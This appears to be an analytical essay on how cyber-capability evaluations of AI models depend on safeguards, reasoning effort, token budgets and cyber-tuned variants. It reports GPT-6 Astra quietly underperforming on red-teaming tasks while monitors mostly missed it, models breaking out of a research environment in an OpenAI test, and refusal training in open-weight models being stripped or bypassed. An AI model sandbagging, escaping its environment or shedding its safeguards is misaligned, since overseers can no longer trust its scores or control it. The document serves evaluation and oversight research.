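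Z.ai added safeguards. Baptista and Chen listed systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But someone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave out Z.ai's screening and monitoring. The refusal training comes with the weights, but users can alter the weights, so the user decides the deployed configuration of a downloaded open-weight model.

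Even GLM-5.3's refusal training seems to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the comparison.

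Irregular's results support the same conclusion. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the lab tested the officially released snapshot of GLM-5.3 on the 13 attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the scenarios at least once. Because it never refused, its failure to complete the other ten is evidence of limited skill or of limits in the test set-up. The three it completed are close to what an attacker could achieve by downloading the model, without persuading a developer to relax any filters.

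An attacker would still need suitable hardware and software to run the model as an agent, and real networks have defenders, which simulated ones often lack. The result therefore doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. But safeguards account for very little of the difference between this test and a real attack, whereas for GPT-6.2 Astra they could account for most of it.

Open and closed models are also hard to compare when a report doesn't say whether safeguards were on. Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the closed models were tested with filters on, blocked requests could have lowered their scores, and the ranking would partly reflect safeguards. If the filters were off, the ranking would be a fairer comparison of skill, but the closed models' scores would overstate what the public can get from them. AsiaOne's *Chinese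 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models in Irregular's scenarios, although it had the best result the lab had recorded for an openly available model.

There is little public evidence so far that the release has led to serious attacks. The AI commentator Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is a fair objection to the more alarming predictions, though a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

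Later evidence is more worrying but less specific. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency linked lower costs for attackers to hacking frameworks used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the evidence concerns open models in general and doesn't show that this one caused the rise. The NCSC also noted that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

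Tests of closed models with safeguards off also give a rough forecast of what attackers will later be able to do with open-weight models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Blanco reports similar exploit counts for the two models, 50 in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. If open models stay four or five months behind, attackers could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's skills by about April 2027. Two comparisons are weak evidence for a date, and GLM-5.3's weaker results on Irregular's long scenarios suggest that open models may take longer to catch up on ranges like Zero Energy.

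## Reasoning effort and token budget

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against well-defended software using "high test-time-compute setups". A reader can't tell from that phrase alone whether the model used more reasoning before each step, ran for longer, or made many attempts at once. Any of these can raise a model's score even if its snapshot and safeguards stay the same.

### Effort, budget and parallel attempts

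Customers can choose the reasoning effort, and a higher level usually costs more and takes longer. The levels have no common scale. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) treated "xhigh" on Anthropic's models and "high" on OpenAI's as the same high effort in its non-cyber tests. OpenAI added a new "max" level with GPT-5.6, so "the highest setting" can refer to different levels on different models.

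The evaluator chooses the token budget, and customers never see it. Some evaluators set the limit in turns, minutes or dollars instead, which makes their results hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that a limit of 250 turns on one software benchmark was equivalent to about 16 million tokens.

Higher effort uses up the budget faster. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and the model reprocesses the whole conversation at every step. After n steps it has processed about 1,000 × n² tokens, so a budget of 2.5 million lasts about 50 steps. If higher effort doubles the tokens per step, the budget lasts only about 35 steps. The extra thinking then has to make each step considerably more useful, or the model will do worse at high effort than at low.

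An evaluator can also run several attempts in parallel and count a success if any of them works. This suits tasks that a model sometimes solves quickly and sometimes misses. It is a poor substitute for one long attempt when a task has many dependent steps, because the attempts can't build on each other's progress. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore all have failed, although a single attempt with 100 million tokens sometimes succeeds.

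McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off on non-cyber tasks by splitting a fixed total budget among ten attempts. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On TerminalBench, where models work at a command line much as they do in hacking tests, it rose only from 66% to 72%, and one of the newer models did worse. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that returns from a longer session eventually declined across four benchmarks, and that beyond some point starting a new attempt gained more than continuing.

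### AISI's study of multi-step attacks

The main evidence on token budgets in long attacks is AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the 32-step company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%.

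In a logarithmic relationship, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the study at 10 million tokens, averaged 9.8 steps on the company network. A 59% gain would bring it to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for it in April with budgets of up to 100 million. That is roughly 6 extra steps for ten times the tokens, or fewer than 2 for each doubling.

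Newer models also did better with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That gain of about 8 steps over eighteen months is not much larger than what Opus 4.6 seems to have gained from a larger budget. If two reports leave out their token budgets, a reader could easily mistake the effect of a larger budget for a year of progress in the models.

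No model in the study finished either range. The best single run reached step 22 of 32. AISI equated that to about 6 of the 14 hours it then estimated an expert would need for the whole attack, an estimate it later raised to about 20 hours. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third.

Those models did not plateau at the budgets tested, but some models that AISI tested later did. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested five models on the company network and counted a model's score as flat if its latest growth rate was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the skills for the next steps. The newer snapshot of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score,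 probably because it had few steps left to complete.

Single tasks show a similar effect. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators typically used. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An evaluator pays that for every task and every repeat, but an attacker with one target might pay it only once. Testing with a low token budget therefore underestimates what ordinary customers, not just governments, could afford to do.

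### Why AISI caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens

Despite these findings, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures *time horizons*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, which means that AISI expects it to complete 80% of similar tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

AISI acknowledges that its token cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap because results from different years are easier to compare if every model had the same limit, and because without a limit the best models solved too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. A horizon is the point where success falls to 80%, so calculating it requires tasks that the model often fails.

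The same cap holds some models back more than others. AISI found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which only the newest models have much chance of solving. When AISI later estimated time horizons at 50 million tokens, one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' rose from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite in May took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

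The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI estimated, with token use capped, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A trend 60% steeper would double about every 2.9 months, though the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover different periods.

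I think the cap is defensible for comparing models under the same conditions, as long as readers do not take the resulting horizon as a limit on what an attacker could do. The growth rate is harder to defend as a measure of general progress because it also depends on the budget. AISI now tests the leading models at several budgets, which addresses much of this problem.

### GPT-5.5 as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro

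OpenAI also offers GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel computation. In the system card, OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

OpenAI did not run GPT-5.5 Pro on its professional capture-the-flag tasks because GPT-5.5 was already near the maximum score. It ran both on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real flaws in web applications, and both scored slightly higher than earlier models. Its table of results for 15 cyber-range scenarios includes GPT-5.5 but not Pro.

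GPT-5.5 works best as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro when the test already gives it many attempts. OpenAI counted a cyber range scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, so Pro could have passed at most one more.

GPT-5.5's failure in one scenario is weaker evidence about Pro than its successes are. If GPT-5.5's true success rate in that scenario were 5%, it would still fail all 16 attempts about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). If Pro ran eight independent attempts at once and always recognised a successful one, it would succeed in about 34% of its runs (1 − 0.95⁸), and would almost certainly pass the scenario if OpenAI gave it 16 runs.

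The proxy is also less reliable for tests that score the average attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of its runs on CyScenarioBench. If each run independently had a 26% chance of success, four parallel attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. But GPT-5.5 solved only 7 of the 11 challenges (64%) in any run, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

OpenAI's biology results show that the setting can affect scores. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and Pro scored 39.3%. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.7%, above the 80% expert baseline, while GPT-5.5 fell short of the baseline after OpenAI excluded refusals. OpenAI later described that test as having 60 questions, so Pro beat the baseline by one question.

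The evidence for cyber is less direct. On SEC-Bench Pro, which asks models to find and reproduce flaws in JavaScript engines, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% and its "ultra" mode 74.3%, according to launch figures repeated by the vendor Penligent. Ultra divides work among subagents, which may not be how OpenAI's Pro works, but the small difference somewhat supports the company's approach.

The proxy matters most when OpenAI wants to rule out its "Critical" threshold, since one success could change the conclusion. For that assessment, OpenAI used test software that let GPT-5.5 pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over several days. GPT-5.5 probably got to do at least as much parallel work as it would for an ordinary Pro customer. This makes the proxy much more convincing there than on a test with only a few attempts.

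### Rankings that depend on the setting

Few evaluators publish cyber scores for one model at several named effort levels. Among the 2026 results published as plain numbers, the largest clean difference between effort levels appears to be in *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Models received the source code of real programs and had to find an input that would make the program take a particular path, which is one of the skills needed to find vulnerabilities but stops short of an attack. GLM-5.1 scored 25.0% at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high.

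Its rank depends on which of these scores a reader sees:

| Model and effort | Tasks solved out of 60 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.1, low | 15 | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.1, medium | 17 | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, default | 18 | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3, default | 21 | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1, high | 23 | 38.3% |

Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 at low and high effort, but ran its rivals, including Kimi K3, only at their default effort. GLM-5.1 solved six fewer tasks than Kimi K3 at low effort and two more at high effort. A table that gave only the models' names could therefore rank either one first with correct numbers. The results also don't show that GLM-5.1 is better at its best, because Kimi K3 might move ahead again at a higher setting.

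Chance could also explain part of the difference. Each model attempted each task once, and by Fisher's exact test, two equally able models would differ by at least 8 tasks out of 60 about 17% of the time. A task-by-task comparison would be more informative, because Fisher's test doesn't account for both runs using the same tasks. GLM-5.1 also solved 14 tasks at its default effort, one fewer than at low effort. Unless the default is lower than "low", this suggests that repeated runs vary by at least a task or two.

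Unlike Shi and colleagues, Amazon found consistent cyber results at low, medium and high reasoning effort in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Because these findings differ, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for effort and has to test each model at each level.

Spending limits can change rankings too. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then rescored the same runs, counting any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The models, tasks and actions were identical in both scorings, so only the limit could change the results. Under the lower limit, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.0% to 91.5% because it solved most challenges cheaply.

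DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% with the lower limit and 86.4% with the higher one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5% with the higher limit, so a reader who unknowingly compared that with DeepSeek's lower-limit score would wrongly conclude that Luna did better under the same conditions. But DeepSeek's lead at the higher limit may have little to do with skill, because Luna refused 10 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in about 87% of the others. In a second set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, Luna scored 72.6%.

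The same change in account status coincided with a much larger increase for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 9.4% to 87.2%. Sol had refused 91% of attempts in the first set of runs. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two dates, so verification may not explain the whole difference. No budget change in their study had nearly as large an effect.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI has started to plot each model's performance across effort levels instead of giving a single score. Secondary sources can still quote a score without its effort level. Penligent's comparison table, for example, lists Sol's 96.7% on capture-the-flag tasks under the model's name alone.

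In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it tests capabilities at maximum effort, to estimate the upper bound, and safety at the lowest effort customers can use, because most usage is at such settings. Both choices are reasonable, but the capability and safety scores then describe different variants, so a reader can't combine them to work out how often the model would refuse a harmful request at maximum effort.

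### A report that lists its settings

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) presents these details well. A table before the results lists the system prompt, the settings that control randomness, the maximum output of 65,536 tokens and the reasoning level for Meta's model and the three open models used for comparison. Only one of the four models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had adjustable reasoning, and Meta ran it at "high". The results tables repeat this setting beside the model's name, so a reader who copies one row is likely to copy the setting too.

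Meta gave each model ten attempts at every hacking challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It chose 15 minutes because successful attempts usually finished well before then and more time added almost nothing. This suggests that the time limit was not the main reason for the low scores (10 of 40 Cybench challenges for Meta's model and 11 for gpt-oss-120b). However, a limit in minutes is harder to reproduce than one in tokens, because the same model gets more done on faster hardware.

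Evaluators who test several token budgets should also publish the number of runs at each. AISI did this in April for the company network. Opus 4.6 had 10 runs at up to 100 million tokens, while three older models had 15 runs at up to 10 million but only 5 beyond that. Above 10 million tokens, the curves for those three models are therefore based on a third as many runs, and a late rise or plateau could easily be due to chance.

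## Fine-tuned and cyber-specific versions

Further training changes a model's weights, unlike a change to the reasoning effort or token budget, yet the developer may add only one word to the model's name. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber from GPT-5.5. The two models differ in what they refuse and who can use them, and since June 2026 they have probably differed in skill too.

### Three purposes of further training

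A developer may train a model to refuse less, so that a security firm with permission to attack a system can get help. It may also train the model to do security work better, for example by rewarding it for exploits that work. When a model's weights are public, evaluators may train a copy to imitate what an attacker could make from the download, by removing refusals and sometimes adding skills.

Training a model to refuse less and training it to be better at cyber tasks can produce similar scores. Suppose a general model refuses 40% of tasks and solves half of the rest, for a score of 30%. A version trained only to stop refusing would score 50%. A version that keeps the refusals but solves 80% of the tasks it attempts would score 48%. Removing the second version's refusals would raise its score to 80%, while the first version has no refusals left to remove.

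A fine-tuned version's score is good evidence of the general model's skill only if the training reduced refusals without adding or damaging skill. Either way, like a helpful-only model's score, it is poor evidence of what ordinary customers can get. The result of a test that imitates an attacker depends on how much data, computing power and expertise the evaluator assumes the attacker has, so it doesn't carry over to an attacker with more.

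### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI's series of cyber-specific versions started with GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI released the next, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May 2026 as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it trained the preview mainly to be more permissive. It did not intend the preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, or expect it to do better on every cyber test.

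OpenAI showed how the GPT-5.5 variants differ using a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes the filters for vetted defenders, wrote one but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber built an attack for use against live targets and took over a practice server with it in a test. OpenAI still recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most security work.

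The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* correctly reported that the preview was less restricted, not smarter, but OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and kept the name. The updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws, and 39.5% on ExploitGym, where they exploit them.

Secondary sources disagree about which model scored 81.8% on CyberGym and 25.95% on ExploitGym, the lower scores that OpenAI used for comparison. The security news site CyberMaterial attributes them to the May preview, while Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* attributes them to the general GPT-5.5. The two models are unlikely to have had exactly the same scores on both tests, so one of these accounts probably names the wrong model.

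The meaning of the improvement depends on which model got the lower score. The two scores correspond to 233 and 355 working attacks on ExploitGym's 898 flaws. If the preview produced the 233, most of the gain is probably skill, because OpenAI had already trained the preview to refuse less. If GPT-5.5 produced them, the general model may have refused to attempt some of the extra 122 attacks.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber

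OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the company started from GPT-5.6 Sol, improved its skill at several specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and building chains of exploits, and reduced its refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) introduced it as a more permissive version of Sol, a description that covers the reduced refusals but not the improved skill.

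Approved customers reach it through Daybreak Red, the upper tier of OpenAI's programme for defenders. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers the general model without the system-level filters. OpenAI measured how often each version would answer advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer:

| Version and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
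| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Turning off the filters made almost no difference here because Sol's own training led it to refuse 98% of the requests. An evaluator who disabled only the filters and called the test "safeguards off" would have learned very little about Sol's skill at these tasks. GPT-5.5-Cyber also failed to complete over 40% of the requests, so a cyber-specific name doesn't guarantee that a model won't refuse.

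The filters seem to matter much more on Cybench, where Sol's score rose sharply after OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues' account. Sol may accept an obvious hacking exercise but refuse to write a tool that steals browser cookies, so refusal rates on one set of tasks don't reliably predict refusals on another.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had extra training, beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on a second internal test, which also graded the written report. OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A customer might not care much about the shorter reports, but someone who saw only the two models' scores on that test could conclude that the cyber version was worse at finding flaws.

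On ExploitBench, Sol with Daybreak Blue access did best at the standard limit of 300 turns. This result is more surprising because the benchmark tests exploit writing, one of the skills that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber in. The tasks are harder than ExploitGym's, with more defences left on and less information about the flaw. When OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than Sol, so a short limit probably holds it back more. An evaluator who wanted the highest score from this family of models would have to test both versions at more than one budget.

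OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in a popular operating system's kernel. This result doesn't show how much the extra training contributed, because there is no count for Sol on the same code.

Customers can select the cyber models through an alias. OpenAI defines its *Daybreak Red* alias as its most advanced cyber models, so the default snapshot can change when a new model is released. In September, the default was GPT-5.6-Cyber. An evaluator who reports testing "Daybreak Red" has named only a level of access, and needs to add the snapshot to identify the model.

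### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI announced a version that it had also trained to respect limits. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Staying in scope is useful to a security firm, whose contract may cover one server but not the one beside it. But it could lower the model's score on a test where the quickest route breaks the rules. An attacker with a less restrained version would have no reason to avoid that route.

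GPT-6 Cyber is a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI first gave it to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the limited release to concern that the model could greatly increase cyberattacks if it fell into the wrong hands.

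OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same test software. This compares a new cyber version with an older general model, so the gap reflects at least two changes, the newer model and the cyber training. GPT-6 Astra, the newer general model, was already much stronger than Sol without the cyber training. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, about two and a half times Sol's 34. If the same ratio held for the Linux flaws, GPT-6 Astra would have exploited about 420, and the cyber training would account for the rise from there to 948. This is only an illustration, because the two tests are very different. Refusals may also have lowered Sol's count. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the same flaws and counting refusals would show much more clearly what the cyber training added.

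The risk rating has the same problem. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The increase may not be an effect of cyber training, because OpenAI had already given the general model that rating in September, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The published ExploitGym scores are also hard to follow from one version to the next:

| Version | When published | ExploitGym score |
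|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated | June 2026 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | November 2026 | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | 48.5% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber appears to be worse than its predecessor, but OpenAI found in August that it was better on this benchmark. The discrepancy probably arose because OpenAI had rebuilt its version of the test in a more secure environment by August. If so, the June score isn't directly comparable with the other two. The gain from GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber is a fairer comparison because both are cyber-specific versions and OpenAI published their scores together.

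### The label on AISI's chart

Press coverage of AISI's May results also confused a general model with its cyber version. AISI attributed three completions of The Last Ones to GPT-5.5 and did not mention GPT-5.5-Cyber. But The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reproduced AISI's chart of progress on that range with a caption and an image description that both named GPT-5.5-Cyber.

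The Decoder may have written "GPT-5.5-Cyber" by mistake, since it was covering that model at the time and mentioned it elsewhere in the article. But it may instead have copied the name from AISI's range chart. It described that chart in enough detail to include the milestone labels, and it named GPT-5.5 in its caption to AISI's other chart. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* followed AISI's text and attributed the result to GPT-5.5, but this doesn't settle the question because it could have repeated an error in that text.

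AISI's wording points to GPT-5.5 but doesn't establish which version AISI ran. OpenAI had also given AISI a GPT-5.5 snapshot that refused less, and someone could have labelled that snapshot "Cyber" in a chart without meaning the product OpenAI sold to defenders.

The mistake would probably matter little for an estimate of skill, because OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less. It would matter more for determining who could repeat the attack, because GPT-5.5 was sold to the public with filters, while only vetted defenders had GPT-5.5-Cyber. AISI could resolve the question by publishing the exact identifier of the model behind each line.

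### Testing both versions of Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models from a Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Its developers, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), report the test condition more clearly in their technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. Before release, they manually tested for offensive cybersecurity and other risks, using release candidates (snapshots considered for publication) alongside copies from which they had removed the refusals.

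The two versions' results are easier to interpret together. If the release candidate refuses and the altered copy succeeds, only the refusals prevent a user from getting the model to carry out the attack. If both fail, the model probably lacks the skill. A developer who tested only the release candidate could not tell these cases apart.

The project also published the weights from several stages of training, along with its training code and data. Outsiders can therefore repeat a test on an earlier stage to see whether later training changed the result, which they can't do with a closed model. Xu and colleagues make clear that the optional thinking mode is a setting of the same model, even where a hosting company lists it as a separate service, so two names can refer to the same Apertus weights.

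An attacker with a model's weights could remove its refusals and also train it on hacking tasks. If a copy with only its refusals removed fails a test, that is evidence about a fairly unambitious attacker who does no further training.

### Fine-tuning before a test of maximum ability

Developers of closed models have written more about testing them without safeguards than about training them for the task. Anthropic tested helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, an approach that removes refusals but doesn't add hacking skill. OpenAI described an internal test in which models broke out of its research environment, and wrote that it runs that evaluation without production classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities." Testing without those classifiers doesn't measure how the model would perform after training on similar tasks.

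The June results for GPT-5.5-Cyber suggest how much task-specific training could matter. If CyberMaterial is right that the lower scores belong to the preview, further training raised the ExploitGym score from 25.95% to 39.5%. Anyone who had treated the preview's score as the maximum would have underestimated the updated version's score by about a third. A score obtained without task-specific training is better described as a lower bound on what the developer, or a thief with the weights and enough expertise, could get from the model.

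GPT-5.6-Cyber comes closest to a disclosed test of this kind. OpenAI trained it on some specialised cyber tasks, tested it again and concluded that it had improved on some of them but still fell short of "Critical". This makes OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-5.6 Sol more convincing than a test of Sol alone would. The test doesn't rule out a higher result, since OpenAI was building a product for defenders and may not have trained the skills that matter most for the threshold. A fine-tuned version can also understate capability, as on ExploitBench, where it would have given a lower estimate than the general model.

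Fine-tuning might also help when a model underperforms without refusing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). Counting refusals would not reveal the problem, since the model appears to try. Training that rewards success could bring out some of the hidden ability. If a little training raised the score a lot, that would be a reason to distrust the original score. A small increase would be a weaker reason to trust it, because the training might have failed.

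The missing training matters less for a claim about what customers can do with a closed model, because they can't change its weights unless the developer offers a fine-tuning service, and the developer can refuse to train on hacking tasks. When a developer does fine-tune a model before a test, readers need to know which tasks it used, because training on exercises very similar to the benchmark can raise the score much more than it raises the model's ability to attack an unfamiliar network.

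## What published reports disclose, and whether it can be matched to the deployed model

Evaluators now usually disclose when they ran a cyber test with safeguards off, but they less often identify the model snapshot precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it is the one customers use.

### What a full disclosure would contain

Two items in the STREAM reporting standard deal with these points. McCaslin and colleagues published the standard in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only chemical and biological tests, although they expected it to extend easily to hacking tests.

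Item 3(i) requires the developer to identify each version it tested and state whether any was identical to the deployed model. The developer must also state whether each version had the full safeguards or a reduced set, and label every result with the version that produced it. If the developer tested only earlier or altered versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how much their ability differs from the deployed model's.

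McCaslin and colleagues would accept a rough estimate, either a comparison of both versions on a benchmark still hard enough to separate them or a short description of the extra training and its likely effect. AISI published something close to such a comparison for Claude Mythos Preview a month after its first report, when it ran a newer snapshot on the same two ranges. The first report would have met the requirement if it had included one sentence warning that the partners had a later and probably stronger snapshot, but AISI could have written that only if Anthropic had told it about the later training.

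Item 3(ii) requires the developer to list the safeguards active in each test and state whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit, the developer must also describe how hard the testers tried, or explain why they didn't, and disclose how far refusals affected the result, for example by counting the tasks the model refused. A reader would need that count to interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy.

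The STREAM standard does not explicitly list reasoning effort. A neighbouring item covers limits on time and tokens, sampling settings such as temperature, and the data used in any fine-tuning. An evaluator could report all of these and still omit the effort level, which can change a model's rank, so a cyber edition of STREAM should include it.

With effort added, an entry for an invented model could be as short as this:

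> We tested the 3 October snapshot of Model X, which has the same weights as the model released on 20 October. Filters were off, but refusal training was in place. The model refused 4 of 120 attempts, so we tried no jailbreaks. We ran it at high effort with 50 million tokens per attempt and did no further training.

Nothing in this entry would help an attacker, but other details might, such as the method testers used to defeat a filter. McCaslin and colleagues let the developer leave such details out of the public report if it gives them to at least one third party, such as a government institute.

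STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a report on a badly designed test could still get full marks. A high grade means only that readers have the information they need to judge the test.

### Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic does well on item 3(i) in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It identifies the snapshots it tested, explains how the two products are related, and states that all capability results in the cyber chapter come from Mythos 5.1 "with safeguards off, via the API".

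Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, and in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Anthropic gave no such figures for Fable 5.1, the publicly available version. Fable's filters fired consistently on all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that it performs almost identically to its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Readers who want to know how well Fable writes exploits therefore have to consult the Opus 4.8 card.

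That conclusion is reasonable for writing exploits but weaker for finding flaws. Every customer can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, although it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers. When the filters let a request through, the subscriber gets the newer model's capability, so the Mythos 5.1 results are probably a better guide than Opus 4.8's. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which uses real open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 produced at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials. That rate doesn't predict Fable's either, because the test also includes starting to build an exploit, which would probably trigger the filters.

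Anthropic also wrote in the card that the results reflect what people with cyber access to Mythos 5.1 can use. On the day of publication, however, its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security firms, did not yet include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic told those firms to use Claude Opus 5 until it did.

Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, so the division between public and restricted models mattered less. Opus 5.5 has its own filters, so this doesn't mean that any customer could write exploits at the Mythos level. But the name "Mythos" no longer implied hacking skill that general models lacked. By late September it mainly implied looser safeguards, so readers can't rely on the product name to judge how capable a tested model was.

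In the same card's tests of malicious agent requests, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the low refusal rate describes the model's own behaviour. A customer who sent the same requests would also have to get past those safeguards.

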